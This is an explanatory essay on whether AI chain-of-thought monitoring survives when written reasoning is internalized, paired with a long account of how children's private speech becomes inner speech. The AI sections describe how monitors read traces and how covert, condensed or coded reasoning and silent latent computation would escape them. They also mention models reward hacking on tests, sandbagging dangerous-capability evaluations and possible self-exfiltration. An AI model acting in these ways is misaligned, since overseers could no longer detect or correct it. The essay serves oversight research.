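# Whether AI reasoning stays open to oversight once written steps become internal computation

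## What written reasoning gives an overseer, and what it means to internalize it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, often write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. This text, called the chain of thought, was first used to get better answers and is now also used for oversight. A person or a separate monitoring program can check the steps for signs of cheating or sabotage and hold back a suspicious action before it does harm.

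Writing out the steps takes time and money, so developers have a reason to do without them. A survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), lists lower cost and faster answers among the advantages of silent reasoning. Internalization is training that gets a model to reach the same answers as before while writing few or no steps instead of many. It moves the reasoning from text into long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. How much an overseer loses depends on why the text was informative.

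### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer updates the list at every position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and begins another pass. Nearly all leading models share this design, which is called the transformer.

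A reasoning model writes its early output to a scratch pad, then feeds that text back through all its layers to produce the next steps (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which in its plainest form rewards only a correct final answer. Because this training doesn't directly reward or punish the written steps, they can be revealing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere point out that the steps may contain things that training punishes in a model's visible output, such as an intent to misbehave. Models caught exploiting a flaw in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

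### Why hard tasks should leave a written trace

Candour alone would be a weak basis for oversight, since a model might simply not write the incriminating part down. Korbak and colleagues have a stronger argument, which starts from the shape of the transformer:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have already computed.
2. Within a forward pass, then, information moves upward, or sideways to later positions. It never moves back down.
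3. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer by one route only: the model writes it as a token and reads the token in again.
4. A task that needs a longer run of dependent steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text.
5. The gravest harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning of that length.
6. Models learn language by predicting human writing, so by default they use the words on the scratch pad roughly as people do.

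It matters whether the steps depend on one another. A machine can add two hundred numbers in eight rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Following two hundred instructions takes two hundred rounds if each instruction needs the result of the one before and none allows a shortcut. The layers are good at the addition, but to follow the instructions a model needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, and a standard transformer keeps them in the written text.

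In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate a limit on how much serial computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break the computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the longest sequence of them. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is at most 4,490 in the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion, so the upper bound is about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times the size.

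Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different count:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling d adds only four operations per layer, so depth closely follows the number of layers. Among models that reason in text and have publicly downloadable parameters, they found none deeper than 17,000. This depth is an upper limit on how long a model can reason without writing steps an overseer can read, and it does not measure how well any model uses that capacity.

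The last two steps of the argument are weaker than the rest. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, particularly as people hand more high-stakes work to AI systems. A model that must reason in text could also still do so in a way no one can follow. The expectation that people will be able to follow it is based on how developers train models today.

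### What internalization does to necessity and to habit

The same paper gives two reasons to hope that a chain of thought will reveal misconduct. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot succeed at some tasks without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The paper describes propensity as useful but not robust, and states that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

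Internalization most directly affects a model's propensity to write out its reasoning. If the model could do a task without writing the steps, it writes them only because of this propensity, which training can change. A penalty on the length of the chain of thought may be enough to make a model skip steps it would otherwise have written.

Necessity is harder to remove, and there are two ways to do it. One is to train a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this adds no depth, because the stack is as tall as before. It changes how much of the available depth the model uses. The puzzle with two hundred instructions may still need the scratch pad while a puzzle with five no longer does, so fewer tasks force the model to write, and the easiest ones drop out first.

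Developers can also change the architecture to raise the limit on how much serial computation a model can do without writing. Kahn describes looped transformers, in which a block of layers takes its own output back as input several times without producing any text. Some designs for latent reasoning, meaning intermediate computation in hidden states that never becomes text, go further and feed the final hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. According to Sheffield and colleagues, this multiplies the depth by the number of silent steps. A model with a depth of 10,000 that takes a thousand such steps has an opaque depth of 10 million. The argument from necessity applies only weakly to such a model, because its design doesn't require it to write.

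### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Three properties of written reasoning do not always occur together, though discussions often conflate them. Legibility is how well a person or a monitoring program can understand a trace by reading it. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property, such as cheating, from what it is allowed to see.

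This example of the difference is adapted from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model is given a mathematics problem too hard for it, along with a note that leaks the answer as the expression 7 + 8 × 2. The model answers 23, and the overseer wants to know whether it used the leak.

| What the trace contains | Legible? | Faithful? | Can a monitor detect the use of the leak? |
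|---|---|---|---|
| It cites the note and works out the sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It reports a flash of inspiration and gives 23 | Yes | No | Probably: no work on the problem leads to 23 |
| It records the use of the note in a private code | No | Yes | Not without the code |
| It sets out plausible algebra that ends in 23 | Yes | No | Only if the algebra has a visible gap |

A trace that credits a flash of inspiration can be wrong about where the idea came from and still reveal what the model is doing. A trace can also omit steps without hindering the monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows this fact can follow the reasoning. They conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard for oversight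 and may be impossible to measure.

METR's results support them. METR built a detector that received the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs in which a model had used a clue and did not flag 96.2 percent of the honest runs. Traces often didn't mention clues that the models could understand without reasoning, but the detector still flagged an average of 99 percent of the runs that used them.

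The same experiments support the argument from necessity. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, the researchers found three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. They had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues. Arav Dhoot found a similar pattern across 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but did so with complex hints at close to the baseline rate. A long trace can still omit a hint the model used. In experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traces that left out such a hint were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned it.

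In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (October 2026) gave models difficult medical cases to diagnose and kept only those in which a model had less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. They varied single facts about the patient and found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent, yet the traces contained almost no mention of either influence.

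The medical results conflict with METR's finding less than they seem to. In METR's hard cases, the model had to work to decipher the clue, so that work appeared in its written reasoning. In the medical cases, the model may need to write out steps such as converting laboratory values, while the patient's sex could sway its answer within a single forward pass. Oversight depends on whether the model must write in order to process the specific thing the overseer is looking for. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable once processing that thing takes many consecutive forward passes of its own, which is much more likely for an elaborate sabotage plan than for a bias.

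### How much reading the chain helps

The broadest measurement of the benefit comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations spread over 24 test environments. They follow three designs:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change altered the model's behaviour.
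- Process evaluations use problems with few valid routes to a solution. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task, and test whether the monitor predicts it.

The score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, state it as

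g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero, so it scores zero.

Intervention evaluations need a correction because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 80 percent of the time with the hint and 20 percent without. Then the hint influenced at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75 percent, of the hinted answers. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60 percent of them, its corrected score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

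This estimate is easy to get wrong when effects are small. Guan and colleagues later found that chance fluctuations could be mistaken for real influence, and that such fluctuations had produced an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run. They now use one part of the samples to decide whether a case counts and the rest to score it.

OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. When monitors were given longer to reason, their scores also rose faster if they could read the chain. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. However, scores were very low on a test of whether models reason openly about pleasing the user. These results are for 2025 models, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, as Axios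 reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The difference between the two monitors' scores matters more here than either score alone. This difference is the chain's oversight value, which measures how much better a monitor does with access to the reasoning than without it. In an invented example, a monitor that reads the chain flags 90 of 100 cheating runs and clears 95 of 100 honest ones, for a score of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that sees only actions flags 50 and clears 90, for a score of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the chain's oversight value on that task is about 0.4.

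Oversight value can be close to zero even where monitorability is high. For example, when an agent deletes a company's records, the log of its actions is enough evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats monitoring actions as a minimum, adequate when harmful acts are plainly incriminating, and rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal currently available. The chain of thought is most valuable when the act looks innocent. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, and only its reason for giving them is alarming.

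### Covert, condensed and restructured reasoning

Knowing that a model has internalized its reasoning doesn't tell us what happened to the steps it used to write out, such as 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which it added to get 17 × 24 = 408.

A model's reasoning becomes covert if it stops showing the steps. It may still compute 340 and 68 in its hidden states but print only 408. An overseer can no longer read the steps but still knows what to look for, so the natural remedy is to translate the hidden states into something readable. A probe or the logit lens might find the 340. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a single property from hidden states. The logit lens converts a hidden state into the words the model would be most likely to output from it.

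Condensed reasoning leaves some of the model's reasoning unwritten, as when it writes only "340 + 68". The loss is slight if a monitor can fill in what is missing, as with 2 × 2 = 4, but serious if the missing part is the model's reason for acting. The remedy in that case is to have the model write more, either by letting it reason for longer or by questioning it afterwards. OpenAI found that questioning generally improved monitorability, though less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it.

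In restructured reasoning, a different procedure has replaced the old one. Perhaps one part of the network now estimates that the product is a little above 400 while another works out that it ends in 8. The numbers 340 and 68 no longer occur anywhere, so a probe could not find them, and an explanation in terms of partial products would be false, however fluent. Someone has to discover the new procedure before anyone can monitor it. Until then, the overseer has to rely on the model's actions.

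These changes can occur together or separately. A model's reasoning may be both covert and condensed, or partly restructured, and evidence of one change is poor evidence of another. Existing tests mostly address a related question, whether the visible text contributes to the model's answer. Liu and colleagues delete the chain of thought, paraphrase it, or replace it with an irrelevant one of equal length, and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. If deletion makes no difference, the model did not need the text. If paraphrasing lowers the probability, the text may hide a code. If an irrelevant chain works as well as the real one, the model is probably computing internally while it writes. None of these results would distinguish covert reasoning from restructured reasoning, because in both cases the visible text does not contribute to the answer.

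Developmental psychology has a much older version of this problem. Young children often talk themselves through a task aloud, which psychologists call private speech. As they grow, this largely gives way to inner speech, or silent speech to oneself. Lev Vygotsky thought inner speech was the same self-guidance turned inward. Psychologists cannot hear inner speech, so they have had to study indirectly whether it keeps the spoken steps, abbreviates them or works in some other way.

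## How children's spoken self-guidance becomes silent

In *The Language and Thought of the Child* (1923), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described young children talking to themselves in classrooms. They commented continually on what they were doing, expected no answer and often didn't seem to care whether anyone was listening. Piaget called this egocentric speech. Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speaking* gives Piaget's figure for children in their seventh year, which was 44 to 47 percent of everything they said. The percentage of remarks addressed to nobody became the usual measure. Most researchers now prefer the term private speech, which describes the behaviour without implying Piaget's explanation. Winsler's *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years* traces the term to the psychologist John Flavell in 1966.

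Piaget argued that much of young children's talk fails as communication because they have trouble taking another person's point of view. He thought this private speech did nothing to help with the task at hand. At seven or eight, when children start wanting to work with others, social speech replaces it. On this account, private speech dies out and no silent, inner form takes its place.

Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, accepted Piaget's observations but rejected his explanation that a private mind slowly becomes social. In Vygotsky's account, children first use speech to deal with other people. Adults direct a child by talking to it, and later the child directs itself in the same way. It does so aloud because it hasn't yet separated talking to itself from talking to others. Once it has, speaking aloud serves no purpose, and the child's self-guidance gradually becomes silent.

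### Vygotsky's experiments

Vygotsky and his colleagues gave children activities much like the ones Piaget had watched, then put obstacles in their way. A child about to draw would find no paper, or no pencil of the right colour. The share of private speech was almost double both Piaget's figure for that age and the share among children who met no obstacle. One child who couldn't find a blue pencil told itself to use the red one and wet it until it looked blue. Another, aged five and a half, broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar, muttered "It's broken", switched to watercolours and drew a streetcar that had been in an accident. Vygotsky thought the remark had plainly changed what the boy did next. It may have, but the broken pencil could also have prompted both the remark and the new picture.

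Older children often looked over the same kind of problem in silence and then solved it. When the researchers asked what they had been thinking, their answers closely resembled what preschoolers say aloud. Vygotsky inferred that older children carry out the same mental operations in silent speech. The answers are better evidence about the content of the thinking than about its form, since a child replying to an adult has to use full sentences whatever form the thinking took.

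In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) based what he called the critical experiment on a situation in which the two theories predict opposite results. Cutting a child off from other people should increase private speech if it comes from a lack of social awareness, but reduce it if it is a branch of social speech that hasn't fully separated.

Vygotsky ran three series of experiments, and in each he first measured what share of a child's speech in an ordinary group was private. In one series he then put the child among children who were deaf or spoke another language, so that nobody nearby could understand. Most of the children he tested stopped talking to themselves, and for the others the share fell on average to an eighth of its earlier level. In another series he placed the child among strangers, behind a table in a corner, or alone, and the share fell to about a sixth. In the last he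 made it harder for the child to speak aloud or be heard. He seated the child far from the others in a large hall, had an orchestra drown out all talk, or allowed the child only to speak quietly or whisper soundlessly, and the share fell by a factor of 5.4.

All three results favour Vygotsky, but they aren't equally strong evidence. His account gives average ratios without saying how many children took part. In the series on the voice, an orchestra loud enough to drown out a child would presumably also make the child harder for an observer to hear, and children would be expected to talk less anyway after an adult tells them to keep quiet. The series with deaf and foreign-speaking playmates is the cleanest test, because little changed except the chance of being understood.

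Adults also complicate Vygotsky's finding, because they talk to themselves mostly when they are alone. In *Private Speech*, a review combined with four new studies, Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968) conclude that the finding can hold only for a transitional stage, in which the child still partly confuses itself with its audience. The experiments bear mainly on where private speech comes from. They don't show whether a child who fell silent among deaf playmates went on guiding itself silently or just stopped.

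### What Vygotsky thought changes on the way in

Vygotsky drew his evidence about what happens to private speech from changes in its form. He reported that a three-year-old's private speech hardly differs from their social speech. By seven, the two differ in nearly every respect, and a listener who can't see what the child is doing can't follow the private speech. He found that private speech became harder to understand as it became rarer, whereas it should have become easier if it were dying out because the child was becoming more social. He compared the drop in audible self-talk to the point when a child stops counting on their fingers but continues to count mentally.

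The clearest change is in grammar. Vygotsky's group found that children's private speech steadily dropped the subject of the sentence and kept the predicate, which is what the sentence asserts about the subject. People waiting for a tram can say "It's coming" without naming the tram, because they all know what "it" is. A person talking to themselves always knows the subject, so they can always leave it out. Vygotsky argued that inner speech consists only of predicates.

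Inner speech also shortens the sounds of words. Vygotsky cites a study of twelve-year-olds in which some children, when thinking a French sentence about the beauty of the Swiss mountains, reduced it to a row of initial letters with a vague outline of hills behind them.

Vygotsky also thought that a word's sense dominates its meaning in inner speech. In this distinction, which he borrowed, meaning is the stable part that a dictionary records, and sense is everything the word calls up in a particular mind at a particular moment. In their research review *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) give the example of "interview", which in conversation refers to an appointment but in a person's head may also carry worry, hope and the need to prepare. Words also combine into compounds and absorb the sense of the words around them. Vygotsky compared this to the title of Gogol's *Dead Souls*.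 The title at first refers to dead serfs who still appear on official lists, but by the end it also covers most of the living characters, for reasons that take the whole book to explain. He concluded that a single word in inner speech can hold an entire chain of reasoning, and that nobody can translate it directly into ordinary language.

Vygotsky observed some of this and extrapolated the rest. He noted which features of private speech grew stronger with age while it was still audible, and projected those trends past the point where it became silent. He could hear the grammar of seven-year-olds becoming more clipped, and from that trend he inferred that inner speech would consist purely of predicates.

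In the terms of the previous section, Vygotsky's inner speech is both covert and condensed, though it is less clear whether it is also restructured. He insisted that the language is restructured, with its own grammar and word meanings, but the older children he studied described much the same steps for getting around an obstacle as the younger ones spoke aloud. His evidence suggests that children's way of talking changes more than their way of solving the problem.

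### Watson's view, and how readable silent speech would be

Vygotsky argued against Piaget and also against a simpler account from John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourism, the school that wanted psychology to study only observable behaviour. Watson held that children's self-directed talk gets quieter until it becomes a whisper and then thought, with nothing important changing except the volume.

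Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, stated the position more carefully than his critics tended to. He denied that thinking is merely speech and wrote that a person thinks with the whole body. But he maintained that what happens when someone sits and thinks is "surely not different in essence" from what happens when they work a problem out in the open. He compared it to giving a friend a cigarette case with a hidden catch and leaving him alone with it. If the friend comes out half an hour later with the case open and unmarked, it is reasonable to suppose that he kept fiddling with it just as he had while being watched.

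Watson had some physical evidence from unpublished work by his colleague Karl Lashley, who recorded a person's tongue movements as they whispered a sentence and then as they thought it. The two tracings matched except in size. When Lashley had the person do other work before thinking the sentence again, the match disappeared. So the movements of silent speech can match those of a whisper, at least briefly, but the match doesn't seem to be stable.

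The two views imply different contents for a perfect recording of silent speech. Suppose a four-year-old says aloud, "The blue pencil is gone, so I'll wet the red one," and at eight solves the same problem silently. If Watson is right, the recording should contain roughly the same sentence, very faint, and anyone could understand it by turning up the volume. If Vygotsky is right, it might contain only "wet", or a private word that stands for the whole trick, and turning up the volume wouldn't help.

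Watson was less optimistic about reading silent thought than his theory suggests. According to Vygotsky, Watson expected that even a recording of it would be unrecognisable to anyone who had not followed the thinking from its complete and social beginnings, because habits develop short cuts. Vygotsky also expected a newcomer to be baffled, but the two disagreed about what it would take to understand the recording. Watson thought someone who had watched the habit form could fill in the gaps left by the short cuts. For Vygotsky, inner speech also needs translating, because the remaining words have meanings that only the speaker knows.

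### Fernyhough's four levels

Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, has proposed a model that leaves room for both kinds of silent speech. It has four levels:

1. External dialogue: the child talks with somebody else, typically an adult who helps with the task.
2. Private speech: the child talks itself through the task aloud.
3. Expanded inner speech: the talk is silent but keeps much of the sound of speech and the back-and-forth of conversation.
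4. Condensed inner speech: the sound and most of the grammar have gone, and the different points of view that made up the conversation are present all at once.

Level 3 is close to what Watson described, and level 4 is close to what Vygotsky described. Geva and Fernyhough (2019) add in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that the meanings in condensed inner speech may be more personal than those in spoken language.

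Children move up through these levels as they develop, but people can also move back down. In Fernyhough's model, condensed inner speech is the default, and stress or a hard problem pushes a person back to the expanded form. Adults can also return to talking aloud. This fits the common experience of muttering over a tax form and a large body of research in which children talk to themselves more when a task is hard.

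The silent part of the model is harder to check because a return from level 4 to level 3 can't be heard, unlike a return from level 2 to level 1. Findings from adults also conflict on how much of the sound of speech remains in inner speech. Geva and Fernyhough cite one group of researchers who found inner speech poorer in sound than spoken language and several who found the sounds fully present. Both findings could be right if people use both forms, particularly since asking someone to say words silently is likely to produce the expanded form.

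### Age trends in private speech

For more than thirty years after Vygotsky's book, nobody systematically checked how private speech changes with age. Kohlberg and colleagues at the University of Chicago did so in the 1960s, starting with 28 children aged 4 to 7. Students followed each child for two school mornings. Private speech made up 32 percent of the 4-year-olds' remarks and 11 percent of the 6-year-olds'. The children who talked to themselves most also tended to talk most to others (a correlation of 0.68). Among the 4-year-olds, private speech made up a somewhat larger share of the more popular children's remarks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that private speech reflects a lack of interest in other people.

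In a second study, 112 children aged 4 to 10 made sticker designs beside an adult who was doing the same and said little. At age 4, private speech was 18 percent of what they said. The share stayed near that level until about 7 and had nearly disappeared by 10. The number of private remarks fell earlier, between 4 and 6, but the percentage stayed up because the children were also saying less to the adult. Anyone comparing studies in this field has to check whether each one reports the number of private remarks or their share of all speech.

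Kohlberg and colleagues found that bright 4-year-olds talked to themselves more than average ones during the sticker task, while among older children the bright ones talked to themselves less. The correlation between IQ and private speech was 0.40 at ages 4 and 5, and about zero at 6 and 7. This is what one would expect if private speech rises and then falls, and brighter children reach the peak earlier. Piaget's theory implies instead that brighter children should talk to themselves less at every age, because they outgrow egocentrism sooner. The results also count against Watson's suggestion that children go quiet because they learn that talking to oneself is bad manners. Bright children might learn that sooner, but that wouldn't explain why they talk to themselves more at first.

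But the evidence for the rise is weak. Kohlberg and colleagues acknowledge that comparing children of different ages does little to settle the question, and they rely on a follow-up a year later that reached only 26 children, in age groups of five to nine. Results from two sessions with the same child correlated at just 0.43.

They used the same 26 children to study when different kinds of private speech appear. They sorted remarks into six types: word play, remarks to objects, descriptions of what the child was doing, questions the child answered itself, comments that guided the next step, and muttering too quiet to make out. Self-guiding comments were the most common type at age 6. Muttering grew with age and was the most common at 8 and 9, and the two trends were close to mirror images. This suggests that self-guidance gets quieter before it stops, though these are shares of a shrinking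 total, so they don't show that older children mutter a great deal. Several later studies, including Bivens and Berk (1990), support the same order: talk unrelated to the task, then comments about the task, then whispers and mutters.

Children's muttering counts against Piaget, since speech that was being replaced by conversation would have no obvious reason to become inaudible first. Psychologists often present it as support for Vygotsky too, but it doesn't favour his account over Watson's. If anything, it fits Watson's better, because the behaviourists thought speech turns into a whisper and then into thought. Vygotsky explicitly rejected that sequence and held that private speech changes in function and grammar before it loses sound. Testing this would require knowing whether muttered remarks are more abbreviated than those spoken aloud, but muttered remarks are by definition the ones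 the observer couldn't make out.

### Practice within a single task

Children change in many ways as they age, so it helps to watch the same children over a few days. Duncan and Pratt (1997), in *Microgenetic Change in the Quantity and Quality of Preschoolers' Private Speech*, filmed forty 5-year-olds in three sessions, usually a few days apart. The children folded paper into objects and arranged picture cards to tell a story. Some items were the same in every session and others were new each time. The table gives the percentage of the children's speech that was private. All the items were new in the first session, so each pair of rows starts with the same percentage.

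| Items | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-folding, same items again | 43.0 | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| Paper-folding, new items | 43.0 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Story cards, same items again | 34.6 | 21.6 | 10.4 |
| Story cards, new items | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.9 |

The rows for new items matter most here because they show that the children still talked to themselves when a task was unfamiliar. They fell quiet only on what they had practised, so growing shy or getting used to the room doesn't explain their silence.

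Duncan and Pratt offer two explanations for the drop in private speech. Practice may have made the items easier, so that they needed less working out of any kind, or the children may have begun to do the same working out silently. Scores on the repeated paper-folding items rose from 43 to 65 percent, which fits the first explanation. On the story cards, private speech fell by more than two thirds even though the improvement in scores was too small to be statistically reliable. This makes the second explanation more plausible, but the children may also have been bored with the story cards. They liked the paper-folding much better, partly because they could take the results home.

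The remaining speech also changed. Vygotsky had described private speech as moving from the end of an action to its beginning, much as a young child draws something and then decides what it is, while an older child says first what the picture will be. Duncan and Pratt coded each private remark by whether it came before an action, or during or after it. On the paper-folding tasks, the share that came before rose from 10 percent in the first session to 26 and then 28 percent. This coding works for mutters, which can't be counted as self-guidance under Kohlberg's categories even when they helped the child.

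### Whether the speech went inward

All of these studies measure audible or nearly audible speech, but they are meant to support a claim about silent speech. A child who stops talking during a task may be saying the same words silently, may know the task too well to need words, or may have switched to another method. Winsler points out that children use several strategies, verbal and otherwise, and vary them between attempts at the same problem. His 2003 work with Jack Naglieri treats private speech as one strategy that children sometimes use, which makes silence even weaker evidence of inner speech.

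A child who stops talking aloud may instead have learned to keep quiet around other people. *Experimental studies of the forms and functions of private speech*, a thesis on young adults, reports two experiments in which every participant talked to themselves, including some who later denied it. It suggests that the decline during childhood, which Piaget and Vygotsky disagreed about, may owe less to speech becoming internal than to a growing awareness that people disapprove of it.

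Another objection is that inner speech might not need private speech. Children seem able to hold the sounds of words in mind from as early as 18 months, well before they talk themselves through tasks. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept that this rules out private speech as a necessary stage on the way to silent language. They reply that Vygotsky's theory has the narrower aim of explaining how children come to use language to direct their own behaviour, whatever ability they already have to form words silently.

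The best reply to the general objection is that several findings, each weak alone, would be odd if private speech had merely stopped. As it becomes rarer, private speech also becomes harder for others to understand. It turns into muttering before it disappears, and it comes back when the task gets harder. Kohlberg and colleagues also describe a memory experiment by Flavell's group in which no kindergarten child reported silent speech without showing some outward sign of it, while about a quarter of the older children did. Manners may well explain part of the decline, especially after age seven, but they don't easily explain a change in grammar.

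This is reasonable evidence that some self-guidance goes inward in many children, but an observer can't use it to determine what a particular silent child is doing. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that a child who says nothing could be using inner speech throughout, and that one who chatters constantly may do so because they haven't yet learned to talk to themselves silently. More direct evidence has to come from the side effects of silent speech. From about the age of seven, for example, children trying to remember a set of items begin to mix up those whose names sound alike, which is hard to explain unless they are saying the names to themselves.

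## How psychologists study speech they can no longer hear

If a child is silently talking through a puzzle, having to say something else at the same time should make the puzzle harder. In a method called articulatory suppression, psychologists have a person repeat a word or recite the months while working, and look for a drop in performance. This tests whether the silent speech helps. Listening for mutters can't test that, because a child's talk might accompany good planning without contributing to it.

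Any second task is distracting, so a fair test needs a control task that distracts about as much but involves no words. In *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough gave children aged about 8 to 10 the Tower of London, a puzzle solved by moving three coloured disks between three pegs, one at a time, to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. The children did some problems while saying "Monday" once a second and others, as the control, while tapping a foot at the same pace.

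In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the 30 children said "Monday" or tapped. This may be because they hardly planned. In the videos, they made their first move after about three seconds and waited no longer on hard problems than on easy ones. The second experiment, with 30 other children, required planning. Each child had to work out the moves mentally and say how many there were before touching the disks. These children solved fewer problems while saying "Monday" than while tapping, and the loss was about the same at every level of difficulty.

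Saying "Monday" may simply have been a harder extra task than tapping. In the second experiment, the children slipped up on it in 20 percent of problems, compared with 9 percent for tapping. But on four-move problems, the more children talked to themselves while tapping, the more their performance tended to drop when they had to say "Monday" (a correlation of 0.47), which suggests that losing their self-talk hurt them. The researchers had expected this link only at medium difficulty, where self-talk is still partly audible and can still help.

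The bigger limitation is that saying "Monday" blocks both audible and silent speech. While tapping, the children talked or muttered to themselves on 47 percent of problems, so some of the speech that saying "Monday" blocked may have been audible.

Results for adults are less consistent. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that suppression impaired adults' planning on tower puzzles in one study but not in another. They suggest that children may use words to make up for a weaker memory for spatial layouts. Suppression impairs adults most clearly when they have to remind themselves of a rule. People who alternate between two kinds of arithmetic slow down at each switch if they cannot talk to themselves, but much less so if a cue on the screen shows which kind comes next.

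If performance drops when people have to repeat a word such as "Monday" during a task, words were helping them, but the drop doesn't show which words. According to Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020), in *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*, this kind of interference also cannot distinguish expanded inner speech from condensed inner speech. The absence of a drop is even harder to interpret. The person may not have been using words, or their inner speech may have become so condensed that it no longer needed the speech processes occupied by repeating "Monday".

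### Confusing names that sound alike

Memory errors are a little more informative, because they can show that someone has turned a picture into the sound of its name. In *Sociocultural Influences on the Development of Verbal Mediation*, Al-Namlah, Fernyhough and Meins tested 121 British and Saudi children aged 4 to 8. The children saw three pictures in a row, with a finger on their lips so that they couldn't name them aloud, and then recalled the names in order. In one session the names began with the same sound, such as cat, clown and cake, and in the other they sounded different, such as house, dog and lamp. The sounds of the names shouldn't affect recall for a child who remembers the pictures only as images.

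The children recalled the different-sounding names better, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for age and verbal ability. Children who used more self-guiding private speech on the Tower of London did slightly better on the different-sounding names than expected from their other scores. General talkativeness showed no such link. The link with private speech fits Vygotsky's idea that children begin to use words for many kinds of thinking at around the same time, but private speech explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

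Psychologists have often taken the appearance of these confusions, at about age seven, as a sign that silent rehearsal has begun. *Absolute and proportional measures of potential markers of rehearsal* (Jarrold, Danielsson and Wang, 2015) draws on evidence that similar names may reduce recall by the same proportion at all ages. If that proportion is a fifth, a child who would have remembered five names loses one on average, which is easy to detect. A child who would have remembered two loses less than half a name, which a short test can easily miss. So a younger child who shows no confusion may still be rehearsing silently, and the confusions are poor evidence of when silent speech begins.

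### Asking people what went through their minds

Questionnaires are the simplest way to ask about inner speech, but people may answer from general beliefs about their own minds. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling to avoid this problem. A beeper sounds at random moments during the day, and the person notes what they were experiencing just before it. A long interview follows. People get better at the task with practice. Vissers and colleagues cite an estimate from sampling studies that adults use expanded inner speech about 20 percent of the time.

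Fernyhough and Borghi note in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* that Hurlburt's method has not always strongly supported the existence of condensed inner speech, although some people endorse questionnaire items that describe it. Either the questionnaires reflect a popular belief about thinking, or condensed speech is too slight for people to notice when the beeper sounds. Repeated questioning in Hurlburt's interviews may also change what people report.

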